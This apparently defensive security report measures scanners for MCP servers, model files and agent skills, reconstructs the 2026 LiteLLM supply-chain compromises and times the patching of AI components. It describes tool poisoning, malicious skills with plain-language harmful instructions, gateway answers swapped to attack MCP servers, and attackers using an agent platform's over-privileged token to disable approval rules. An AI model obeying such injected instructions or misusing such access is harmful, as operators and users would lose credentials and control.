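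A scan that finds no tool poisoning is convincing only if the scanner catches most poisoning. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that mcp-scan detected four of 120 malicious servers built for the study, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. Its makers probably didn't design mcp-scan to find all of these attacks, but the evidence still rules out only widespread, obvious poisoning. An operator with limited time should check for a missing login first.

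### Trend's AI sweep of 19,000 servers

A language model can follow text through a program, so it should do better than a pattern scanner on flaws such as command injection. TrendAI's researchers tried this on more than 19,000 open-source MCP servers, and *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser) describes how they narrowed down the results.

| Step | Who or what did it | Possible flaws left |
|---|---|---|
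| Read all the source code | An agent using Google's Gemini | 17,558 |
| Remove obvious mistakes | The same model with a more critical prompt | Just over 15,000 |
| Draw a random sample | The researchers | 2,287 |
| Check the sample against the code | An agent using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 438 |
| Read what remained | The researchers | 93 |

Of the 438 flaws that the last AI check reported, 93 (21%) were real. In over half of the 438 reports, the agent ignored the surrounding program. For example, it reported that an attacker could use database injection to change data that the server already let its users change. In another 17%, it reported missing authentication even though the researchers had told it not to. The most common real flaws were database injection, remote code execution and unsafe file paths.

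Oliveira and Fiser estimate that all the servers together contain about 770 exploitable flaws. They reach this number by noting that 93 is 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled alarms and then taking 4.1% of 19,000 servers. But they sampled alarms, not servers, so they should have multiplied by the number of alarms left after the second step:

15,000 × 93 ÷ 2,287 ≈ 610

Sampling error alone gives the estimate of 610 flaws a range of roughly 490 to 730. The number of affected servers is lower, because the 93 flaws came from only 68 repositories. At that ratio, 610 flaws would be spread over fewer than 450 servers, a little over 2% of the total, whereas Oliveira and Fiser suggest about 4%.

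The true number could also be higher. Nobody read the 1,849 sampled alarms that Claude rejected. If Claude recognised only 60% of the real flaws, the lowest recall the researchers consider, the estimate rises to about 1,000. No estimate of this kind includes flaws that Gemini missed.

The sweep also provides a rare measurement of AI-written code. The researchers found signs of it in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with at least 20% of all repositories. The signs included emoji in the source code and unusually many error handlers. A large program has more places where both these signs and flaws can appear, and Kraishan found that servers with more files were much more likely to raise a serious alarm. The difference might be much smaller among programs of the same size.

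The 21% precision figure comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model from 2025, so it does not represent AI review in general. Project Glasswing's precision was 94.2%, though that figure mainly covers its most serious findings.

### What researchers mean by "confirmed"

In its later study of 9,695 servers, TrendAI called the issues in 2,259 of them "confirmed", but people had checked only a random selection, so most of the 2,259 are better described as suspected of having a flaw. They make up about 23% of the servers studied, which is about ten times the share that the sweep implies.

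The later study lists 2,928 issues, excluding missing authentication, and the hand-checked sample gives a rough idea of how many are real. If the same share were real as among the alarms Claude kept, about 620 would be real. If the share matched that of all the sampled alarms, only about 120 would be. Even if every real flaw were in a different server, they would affect between 1% and 6% of the 9,695 servers.

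*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter terms. Its analyser, SCAN-MCP, combines a language model with fixed checks on the code. A result is a candidate when the code makes an attack plausible, and a reported finding when the analyser also outlines an attack and its expected effect. A finding is confirmed only after a person has produced that effect on an isolated machine.

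SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 findings across 10,121 servers. The researchers tested 150 findings from 100 of the servers and confirmed 124, a precision of 83%. Twenty of the 150 involved combinations of tools that seem safe separately, and 19 of those were real. For example, a server might block a command that deletes files but let the user save a script containing that command and then run the script. Someone who reviews each tool by itself could easily miss this.

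But SCAN-MCP isn't necessarily four times as precise as Trend's agents, because the teams counted different things as flaws. Zha and colleagues assume that a stranger can ask the server to use its tools. Trend's researchers often dismissed alarms about servers that run only on the user's own machine, since an attacker who can send requests to one usually has access to the machine already. They acknowledge that some of the flaws they dismissed are exploitable. For example, an attacker who takes over an AI gateway could replace the model's answers with instructions that attack an MCP server on the user's laptop.

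The 83% may not hold for all 27,123 findings either. The tested subset had 1.5 findings per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and a much smaller share of its findings involved combinations of tools.

### Malicious model files and skills

An advantage of malware scanners is that researchers can measure their recall by testing them on known malicious files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports results for 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle-based models.

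| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 83% | 94% |
| ModelScan | 82% | 89% |
| ModelShield, which watches what a file does | 100% | 56% |

PickleScan and ModelScan, which don't run the file, each falsely flagged 16 harmless models, often because of a function that harmless models also use. In an earlier test with the same collection, *PickleBall* (2025) reported no false positives for ModelScan but the same nine misses. The scanner's rules may have changed between the tests, so an operator should check which version a published figure refers to. Running the files and watching their behaviour produced no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files. Some of those couldn't do anything harmful because they relied on a file missing from the collection.

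Agent skills are harder to judge because a harmful step can be written in plain English. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 81% | 98% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 71% | 93% | 1,465 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 93% | 29% | 82 |
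| VirusTotal | 99.5% | 22% | 4 |

No scanner in the table combines high recall with few false alarms. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate test with 9,740 skills, found the same trade-off. Detectors trained on examples caught most malicious skills but flagged too many unfamiliar harmless ones.

These precision figures would be far lower in a real marketplace, where malicious skills are rare. About half the skills in the tests were malicious, whereas ClawHub's own review judged 206 of 67,453 to be malicious, or 0.3%. If that count is right and the Sentry scanner performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 203 of the 206 but also flag nearly 16,000 harmless skills, so its precision would be just over 1%. VirusTotal would flag only about 110 skills, about 40% of them malicious, but it would miss more than 160 malicious skills.

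In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) checked the scanners on real ClawHub skills. Two people reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They were looking for anything that needed a person's attention, which is broader than malware. A scanner based on a language model had a recall of 61%, compared with 25% for VirusTotal and 22% for a scanner that looks for code patterns. The reviewers thought about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged deserved a warning. The sample came from just 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could still verify, so these rates may not apply to the whole marketplace.

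Combining scanners raises recall but creates a lot of work. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared three scanners on all 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 53% of the skills, while all three flagged only 0.7%. A marketplace that investigated every alarm would have to review 35,600 skills. Requiring all three scanners to agree would reduce that to 468, but the marketplace would miss nearly everything that only one scanner can detect.

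The scanners' results differ largely because they examine different things. VirusTotal checks bundled files for malware, and it flagged 150 of the 206 skills ClawHub labeled malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and permissions. It flagged only 14 of those 206, but three-quarters of the skills ClawHub labeled suspicious. ClawHub's labels are also automated, so these figures measure agreement between programs and may not reflect accuracy.

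Some of the disagreement between scanners is only about what to call a risk. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 80% of the risks reported for 386 skills appeared in only one scanner's reports. But in a separate set of malicious skills, two scanners flagged the same command, which downloaded and ran a script. One called it a supply-chain attack and the other called it remote code execution, so a simple comparison counts two risks. Gao and colleagues also warn against trusting agreement, because scanners that look for the same things can all miss the same attack.

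### What skilled people find

People who report a flaw often have to prove it. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, contestants have a few minutes to break into an up-to-date product in front of the organisers. An attack that fails earns nothing, so nearly all the flaws in the published results are real.

The contest in Berlin in May 2025 was the first with a category for AI infrastructure. Contestants broke into the Chroma and Redis databases, NVIDIA's Triton inference server and its Container Toolkit. Seven of the 28 previously unknown flaws that the organisers bought were in the AI category. Wiz used a flaw in the Container Toolkit that was later listed as CVE-2025-23266. An audit of the toolkit could have found it, but a scanner looking for known patterns probably wouldn't have, because the dangerous step was an ordinary feature that relied on settings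 it shouldn't have. Several teams also attacked Triton with a flaw that NVIDIA already knew about but hadn't yet fixed.

Paid bug bounty reports should also have high precision, once somebody has weeded out the invalid ones. But neither contests nor bounties measure recall. Contestants choose their targets and stop when they have an attack that works. An audit covers more of the program, but the auditors can't tell how many flaws they missed. Two teams could estimate this by reviewing the same version separately. If one team finds ten flaws and the other finds 12, with four in common, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws, there are about 30, and the two teams together have found 18. The real total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Few makers will pay for two audits of one version, but doing so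 would be a useful experiment on a widely used component such as vLLM.

### Choosing a review for each kind of flaw

Someone planning a review can use these results to decide where each method is worth its cost.

| What the reviewer is looking for | Best method | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed dependency versions, credentials passed to other services | Pattern scanner | About one alarm in five to one in 14 is false |
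| Command or database injection | AI reviewer, with a person reproducing each result | It may ignore what users can already do |
| Tools that are dangerous only in combination | Analyser that follows data between tools | Most of its reports remain untested |
| Malware in a model file or skill | Malware scanner | It can miss new methods and plain-language instructions |
| Harmful instructions in a skill | Language model, followed by a person | It flags many harmless skills |
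| Misplaced trust between components | Experienced auditor | Nobody knows how much the auditor missed |

Kraishan suggests letting the most precise pattern checks block a release automatically, and using a program that traces the data to filter command injection alarms before a person reviews them. This seems right for a small team, which could run the automatic checks on every version and manually review only the few alarms that remain.

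A scan of source code can't show whether a particular installation is safe, because the running server may be a different version or have different settings. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers on the internet for this reason. In Cankurt's audit, a scanner of configuration files reported that seven remote servers lacked a login, but three of them refused requests without one.

A review may also go out of date quickly. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 370 had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. Most of these moves were probably routine, but an installed client isn't notified of them, so a user who reviewed the old server could send data to one that nobody has checked.

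## Whether review would have stopped the LiteLLM attacks

Even a line-by-line review of LiteLLM's public source code would not have found the malware that attackers delivered to its users in March and October 2026. Both times, the attackers left that code alone and targeted the process that turns it into an installable package. LiteLLM is a useful test case because the second attack succeeded even though its maintainers had responded to the first by rebuilding that process, bringing in outside auditors and starting a bug bounty.

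### March: a malicious scanner

The first attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that many projects run automatically to check their software for known flaws. On 19 March the TeamPCP group misused an account that Trivy's developers kept for automated tasks to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a label that anyone who controls the repository can move to different code, so projects that requested an older version of the add-on by its tag could also get the malware.

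LiteLLM's build system ran the malicious scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three reasons why this did so much damage. Every build step ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to registries of Docker images, the files used to start containers, so the scanner could read publishing passwords it didn't need. LiteLLM also hadn't pinned the scanner, Trivy, to an exact version.

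Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. LiteLLM's account, which places it on CircleCI, is more likely because the company knows its own build system, and BoostSecurity reports that an outside researcher also connected the attack to CircleCI. The remedy depends on which service was involved. On CircleCI, requesting an older Trivy version by number would probably have been enough. On GitHub Actions, a project that used trivy-action needed to request the code by its hash, because an attacker can't move a hash to different code.

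At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, without using LiteLLM's build system. Version 1.82.8 followed within 13 minutes, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. The first version hid malware in the gateway's server program. The second also installed a `.pth` file, which Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran alongside any Python program on the machine. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines, then sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's.

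The malware was discovered because of a mistake in its code. It started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk reports that this happened to a developer named McMahon, who found the file and published a warning. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* attributes the discovery to luck and argues that better-written malware would still be stealing secrets. That probably goes too far, since security companies routinely scan new PyPI packages, but they might have taken much longer to find it.

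Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available, partly because they use different end points. Dholakia and Jaffer say about 40 minutes, ending when PyPI quarantined the versions. Other early accounts say two to three hours. Xygeni says about five and a half hours, ending when the versions were deleted. LiteLLM's advice covers everyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. The 40-minute figure is the best measure of how long people could download the versions directly from PyPI, but LiteLLM's longer window is sensible because a company's own copy of PyPI can keep serving a package after PyPI has blocked it.

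Xygeni gives LiteLLM's usual traffic as about 3.6 million downloads a day. At that rate, there would have been around 100,000 downloads in 40 minutes:

3,600,000 × 40 ÷ 1,440 = 100,000

Many of those downloads would have been of older, harmless versions. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. The number of pipelines is hard to reconcile with 100,000 downloads. It may include pipelines that never installed LiteLLM but that the attackers could have reached with stolen credentials.

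Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe. So were users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, because its build also used pinned packages. Tools that check installed packages against public lists of known flaws were little help in those 40 minutes. Schaumann (2026) forwarded the official advisory to a security mailing list only the next day, in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

### Seven months of repairs

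LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its keys and deleted about 6,000 old branches of its code. It hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to investigate. It also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the public source code and found no tampering.

LiteLLM introduced a new release pipeline on 30 March. According to Penligent, the main changes included separate environments for testing and releasing, Docker tags that nobody can move, and signed Docker images. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which replaces the long-lived password. Before a project publishes, PyPI checks that the request comes from an approved build job and then issues credentials that expire within minutes, so a program that stole them would have little time to use them.

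Veria Labs audited the gateway, and LiteLLM started paying for reports of supply-chain weaknesses and of ways to use the gateway without a key. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) also used Claude Code to search the gateway for places where outside input could run as code. The table lists the main flaws that became known between the two attacks, except the MCP command flaw that OX Security reported.

| Flaw | Who reported it | What an attacker needed |
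|---|---|---|
| Two high-severity flaws fixed in version 1.83.0 | Veria Labs or independent researchers | A valid key |
| One user could pass as another (CVE-2026-35030) | Veria Labs or independent researchers | An optional login method switched on |
| Database injection in the key check (CVE-2026-42208) | A bug bounty participant | Network access to the gateway |
| Management pages open without a key (CVE-2026-48710) | Two outside researchers | An installation that met three conditions |
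| MCP sessions that accepted any token (CVE-2026-59822) | Shriki | Network access to the gateway |
| Custom filters that could run code with full rights (CVE-2026-59821) | Shriki | A login |

The flaw that let one user pass as another came from how the gateway stored the details of recently checked users to save time. According to PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Token Collision Weakens Authentication (CVE-2026-35030)*, it stored those details under the first 20 characters of each user's login token. An attacker who made a token starting with the same 20 characters could get that user's identity. A careful reader of the code should notice this, and the audit and outside reports were clearly worthwhile.

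It is also hard to establish that a program is safe. On 27 March Dholakia and Jaffer wrote that, on the evidence so far, "no unauthenticated attacks can be made against LiteLLM Proxy", but the database injection flaw was already in the code. They say it affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.83.0, the release that fixed the first flaws in the table. A request reaches the faulty code before the gateway has finished checking its key, so an attacker didn't need a valid one. Veria Labs was still auditing LiteLLM on 27 March and may not have reached that part of the code.

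In July, LiteLLM (2026) announced 38 security fixes in a single monthly update. The October attackers used none of the flaws in the table.

### October: LiteLLM's own pipeline

The second attack began with a leaked key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that lets AI agents propose changes to code. The team quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and drew up a list of keys to revoke. But it never revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied the file could still use it.

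The agent platform needed access to GitHub to propose its changes. It held a token from the account of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, with all of the owner's rights, although LiteLLM could have created a separate account with few rights. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attackers used the master key to get into the platform and took the token. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor login, so it didn't require a second proof of identity before sensitive changes.

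The attackers then added build jobs to LiteLLM's internal repositories and used them to steal whatever secrets those jobs could read, including tokens belonging to two engineers. Dholakia and Jaff had named long-lived credentials in the build environment as a cause of the March attack. LiteLLM had since removed the PyPI password, but the engineers' tokens were almost as useful to the attackers.

Next, the attackers tried to change LiteLLM's release repository, which holds the instructions for building and publishing a new version, so that it would build from a malicious copy of the project. They first proposed this as an ordinary change, but strict approval rules blocked it. They then used the owner's token to turn off the rules and made the change without approval.

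A release normally also needed an authorised engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That week, LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release so that it could publish fixes more often. The attackers had enough stolen tokens to act as both engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the attackers could also have used the owner's token to remove the device rule. The relaxed rule probably just let them attract less attention.

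At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October (4:40 a.m. in California), LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. The maintainers noticed shortly before 13:00, and downloads from PyPI stopped at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the maintainers had to wake the people who could remove them.

This time the official Docker images contained the malware, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable", according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). Users who had switched to the Docker images because they were safe in March were unprotected unless they had also pinned the version. Customers with LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

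The malware again ran every time Python started. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found two parts, one to steal credentials and one to give the attackers continuing access. KIberblick reports that the malware also took the provider keys stored in the gateway's database. Users had to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version, because installing over them wasn't enough. As of 31 October, nobody knew how many systems had installed the release (Neely, 2026, *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*).

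LiteLLM's first explanation was partly wrong. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) records that, on the day of the attack, the company thought the tokens had come from the logs of an in-house gateway open to the internet. The company also wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang's report of 23 October traced the tokens to the leaked master key instead of the logs. The report also shows that the controls were not independent, since one GitHub account could switch most of them off.

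LiteLLM (2026) published another post on 30 October about why the March hardening had not prevented the October attack. The change in the attackers' method explains much of this. In March they stole a password and published from outside the pipeline, so LiteLLM made the pipeline the only way to publish. In October they took control of the pipeline, and PyPI gave it new credentials as it would for any other release.

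### The practices that would have interrupted them

Several of the usual recommendations would have stopped one attack and done nothing about the other.

| Practice | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the gateway's code | No effect, because the malware was never in the public code | No effect, for the same reason |
| Pinned build tools | Would probably have kept the malicious Trivy out of the build | No effect, because the attackers didn't go through a build tool |
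| Short-lived publishing rights | Would have left no lasting PyPI password to steal | In place, but the attackers controlled the pipeline that received them |
| Signing | Would have exposed the direct upload to anyone who checked | In place, but the pipeline signed the malware |
| Second approval | No effect on a direct upload, unless PyPI required it too | Would have forced the attackers to disable another rule |
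| Delayed installation | A one-day wait would have avoided both versions | A one-day wait would have avoided the release |
| Prompt revocation of exposed keys | Possible in the five days after the Trivy attack, if LiteLLM had known it was affected | Would have closed the way in that the attackers used |
| Comparing each package with the public source | Would have revealed the added malware | Would have revealed the added malware |

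The entries for March assume that LiteLLM could have adopted each practice beforehand. Signing could have helped only if LiteLLM had signed its Python packages and users had checked the signatures. The signatures it introduced afterwards were for its Docker images, and users who install a package with a single command rarely check a signature by hand.

Only delaying installation or comparing the package with its source code would have protected users from both attacks. Waiting works if somebody else discovers the malware first, and it delays genuine fixes. Comparison doesn't depend on an earlier victim. After March, LiteLLM checked its old releases against the matching source code, and an outside service could do the same for every new release within minutes. Such a check would have found a file in the March package that didn't exist in the repository, and code in the October package that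 came from somewhere else.

A Python package is fairly easy to compare with its source, because it mostly consists of the source files themselves. LiteLLM is moving parts of its gateway to Rust, which developers compile into machine code before release. A reviewer can't compare a compiled file with the source line by line, so LiteLLM should make its builds reproducible before much more of the gateway is in Rust.

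Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, which is safer because there is no signing key to steal. Each signature records which build job made the release, and users check that it was the official one. The command for checking a December version, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), accepts a signature only from the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. But the October attackers changed the instructions in that same repository, so their release would probably have passed this check too.

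### Reviewing a release process

Reviewers auditing code start with the program and look for what an outsider can make it do. To review a release process, it is better to start with the published package and work backwards. Reviewers list every account that can publish the package, change its build instructions or change the approval rules, then check where each account's passwords and tokens are stored.

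Asking those questions at LiteLLM in September 2026 would have led reviewers from PyPI to the release repository and on to the owner of the GitHub organisation. A search for the owner's tokens should then have turned up the agent platform. Reviewers could have seen that an experimental tool had permission to change everything the company published without reading the platform's code. An operator makes the same inventory of its AI components, but a maker also has to include its own internal tools.

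An auditor hired to examine the gateway could easily have considered the agent platform out of scope, just as Hugging Face's conversion service was outside the safetensors audit. But Dholakia and Jaff say that Veria Labs would also review LiteLLM's improvements to its release process. Those improvements initially blocked the attackers, who couldn't get their change approved until they turned the rules off. The March work might still have stopped a thief who didn't have the owner's token.

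The reviewer should therefore test what happens when someone with full rights misbehaves. An owner can turn off a protection on GitHub, so an approval rule there can't protect against an owner's stolen token. PyPI could enforce a second approval itself, using accounts that GitHub's owner doesn't control. A simpler measure is to alert the whole team whenever somebody turns off a protection. The attackers had the owner's rights for 11 days, and Jensen and Wang believe they used several identities partly to avoid conspicuous activity in the audit log. An alert that nobody can switch off from GitHub would have made it harder for them to go unnoticed.

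Settings also need checking more than once a year. Someone reviewing the pipeline a month before the attack would have recorded that every release needed the device in the office, but that was no longer true by the week of the attack. A program could compare the current approval rules with the reviewed ones every day and block publishing if they differ. It would have to run outside the accounts it checks.

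Certificates are a weak substitute for this work. Six days after the March attack, LiteLLM announced that it had renewed its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, for which outside auditors examine a company's security procedures. It published an updated SOC 2 report on 8 September, by which time the leaked master key had worked for more than three months. The auditors may have examined an earlier period, and they normally check samples of a company's records instead of looking for every forgotten key. Even so, a customer who asked for the report would not have learned about the danger.

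More reading of the gateway's code wouldn't have helped either. On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported flaws that users needed to patch immediately, but the attackers had already held the owner's token for five days. Trail of Bits' later review and LiteLLM's private registry also deal only with flaws in the gateway. Those flaws are serious, and Shriki confirmed that one was exploitable on hundreds of public installations. A maker needs both kinds of review because neither covers the other.

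### Mistral and Zeabur

The compromise of Mistral AI's Python package suggests that the problem extends beyond LiteLLM, a small company that may have been unlucky and careless with one key. Mistral is a large French company that trains its own models. On 11 May 2026 the security company Aikido discovered a campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, in which attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. One of the two on PyPI was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the package developers use to connect Python programs to Mistral's models.

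The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of through the package, as it explained to users the next day. Operators can avoid packages in the same way, since a component they never install can't bring in a hijacked release. This isn't always practical, because writing your own connection to every service creates more code to review.

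The Mistral case shows that attackers can get malicious releases published under a large AI company's name. It is weaker evidence about which safeguard would have helped, because LiteLLM didn't explain in its notice how the attackers gained publishing access. A campaign that reached more than 170 packages is also unlikely to have depended on one company's forgotten key.

LiteLLM's October failure more closely resembles one at Zeabur, a small company that runs its customers' applications. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) lists both companies among six suppliers that told customers about leaked secrets between 14 and 21 October. Attackers used Zeabur's own leaked credentials to read about 3.2 million customer settings, the kind of record where developers keep passwords and provider keys. Zeabur had replaced its credentials after a breach in August but missed its administrator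 tokens, which had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024.

Heaton picked these companies because they had leaks, so their cases don't show how common the mistake is. But Zeabur and LiteLLM both knew they had to replace their keys, and each missed an important one. Each could then have tested whether any old key still worked. Testing LiteLLM's master key in May would have taken a few seconds.

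## Whether fixes can reach users before attackers do

Once a company replaces a leaked key, the old one stops working for everyone who stole it. A flaw in a widely used component takes longer to deal with, because the maker's fix protects each operator only after they install it. The fix is usually public, so attackers can read it and learn where the flaw is.

### From a report to an installed fix

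LiteLLM followed the usual process for a database flaw (CVE-2026-42208) in April 2026. According to Dholakia and Jaffer, a bug bounty participant reported the flaw, and the company reviewed the report, fixed the flaw in a stable release and then published an advisory. Each operator still had to hear about the advisory and install the new version.

Writing a patch can take weeks, and the patch may then reach some users before others. LiteLLM first released its patch for the MCP command flaw in a nightly build, an early version meant for testing. The first stable version with the patch, 1.83.7, came out on 19 April, according to The Hacker News (2026). OX Security had published its description of the flaw four days earlier.

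The next delay comes after the maker publishes an advisory, usually on its project's own GitHub page, which few operators watch. Alert tools such as Dependabot rely on GitHub's main advisory database, which may list the advisory days later. The table shows this delay for LiteLLM's database flaw and for a flaw in LMDeploy, an inference server, that became public the same week.

| Event in April 2026 (UTC) | LiteLLM | LMDeploy |
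|---|---|---|
| Advisory on the project's own page | 20 April, 21:14 | 18 April, 15:09 |
| Advisory in GitHub's main database | 24 April, 16:17 | 21 April, 15:04 |
| First attack that researchers saw | 26 April, 04:24 | 22 April, 03:35 |
| Time from the main database to the attack | 36 hours 7 minutes | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| Time from the project's page to the attack | 5 days 7 hours | 3 days 12 hours |

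Other lists can be much slower. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) covers a LiteLLM flaw that let any logged-in user change the gateway's settings. The entry is dated 13 July, 105 days after Dholakia and Jaffer announced the fixed version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. On 6 December a CVE appeared for another LiteLLM flaw, which lets a stranger read files and has the maximum severity score of 10. OffSeq (2026), a threat-tracking service, lists four fixed versions, all public since 27 October. An operator whose scanner looks only for CVEs would have learned of this flaw 40 days after the fixes were released.

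### The attacks on LMDeploy and LiteLLM

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, serves models that read text and images. It had a server-side request forgery vulnerability. When a request contained the address of an image, the server fetched the image without checking whether the address was inside the operator's own network.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) is the original source of the widely repeated figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes. Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting attacks on cloud systems, put a decoy running the vulnerable software online shortly after the advisory reached GitHub's main database. An attacker sent the decoy ten requests in eight minutes, first trying to make the image loader fetch the machine's cloud credentials, then looking for databases and management pages on the same machine.

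Nobody had published a working attack at that point. The advisory named the file, the parameter and the missing check, and Sysdig argues that a language model can turn an advisory like that into an attack. That's plausible, but the ten requests don't show whether this attacker used a language model.

The 12-hour figure is a fair measure of how long an operator had to act after GitHub's alert. It is a weaker measure of how fast the attacker worked, since the same advisory had been on LMDeploy's page for three and a half days. Sysdig leaves those days out because searching every project's page isn't easy. Counting from the entry in the US government's vulnerability database gives about 30 hours. Someone may also have attacked a real server before the decoy was online.

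Sysdig's researchers saw the LiteLLM attack too. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the attacker went straight for the three database tables that hold users' keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. When one table name didn't work, the attacker tried again with the capital letters LiteLLM uses. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's code or had help from a language model. Sysdig saw no sign of anyone using a stolen key afterwards. (The Hacker News gives the interval as 26 hours, which conflicts with Clark's timeline.)

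Clark adds that attackers were even faster with a flaw in marimo, a Python notebook, but gives no time for it. A handful of attempts that one security company chose to write about can't establish a typical interval, but they show that monthly updates are too slow for a component that strangers can reach. LMDeploy had fewer than 8,000 stars on GitHub, so operators can't count on attackers ignoring a less popular server.

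### How many stay unpatched

Black Kite, which rates companies' security for their customers, found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies (about 6,200), according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Security ratings of this kind rely mostly on what is visible from outside. A rating company works out which internet addresses belong to a firm, reads the software versions that the firm's servers reveal, and looks them up in lists of known flaws. This is a reasonable way to find an old web server or a neglected login page, but it can't detect a GPU driver, an inference server behind a firewall or a Python package inside a container. An unpatched flaw found this way at an AI company could be in its mail server and unrelated to AI.

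Version numbers can also make a repaired server look vulnerable. LiteLLM fixed its management-page flaw in version 1.84.0 and later added more protection to several version lines, including a patched edition of 1.83.10. A rater who assumed everything below 1.84.0 was vulnerable would wrongly mark down an operator using that edition. So the 34.2% figure is decent evidence that many AI suppliers neglect something on the public internet, but a buyer can't use it to determine how many AI components lack a fix.

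Testing one product for one flaw is more informative. Shriki scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways and found hundreds open to the MCP session flaw, so the vulnerable share could be anything from about 7% to 30%. Wiz itself had discovered the flaw, so some of those operators may have had no fix to install when the test ran. A better study would repeat the test one day, one week and one month after a fix came out.

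### Waiting a week or updating at once

Many security teams want updates installed quickly, while others advise waiting a week before installing any new version. Both rules make sense. Anyone who waited a week avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases in March and October. The March release was available for about 40 minutes and the October one, by KIberblick's times, for at most 2 hours and 41 minutes, counting the Docker images.

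The wait mostly protects machines that update automatically. A build job that installed the newest version from PyPI every hour had a two-in-three chance of hitting the 40-minute window in March and was certain to hit the October one. Someone who updated by hand once in March, at a random time, had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting that month's window.

A week was too long to take to install the fixes for the two April flaws. The next table is based on the assumption that LMDeploy's fixed version came out at the same time as the advisory on its own page. It also distinguishes between operators who start counting the days at the release and those who start only when GitHub's alert arrives.

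| When the operator installs the fix | LiteLLM | LMDeploy |
|---|---|---|
| One day after the release | More than five days before the attack | Two and a half days before |
| One week after the release | On the day of the attack | Three and a half days after |
| One day after the alert | 12 hours before | 11 and a half hours after |
| One week after the alert | Five and a half days after | Six and a half days after |

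Waiting one day after release before installing would have avoided both malicious versions and both attacks. But waiting only helps if somebody else notices the malware within that day, and in March that happened only because the malware had a bug. A stealthier release could go unnoticed for longer than users can safely delay urgent fixes.

How long an operator should wait before installing an update also depends on who can reach the component. A gateway on the public internet needs fixes much sooner than an isolated one, whose operator can wait. But a malicious release is just as dangerous on an isolated gateway unless the operator also restricts outgoing traffic, because the malware runs inside the network from the start.

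Operators can sometimes block an attack while they wait for a fix. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests using a proxy to remove image addresses from requests, or turning off image models. It also recommends a cloud setting that gives out credentials only in exchange for a session token, which attackers couldn't get through this flaw. That setting would have protected the credentials even before anyone knew about the flaw.

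### A faster route for security fixes

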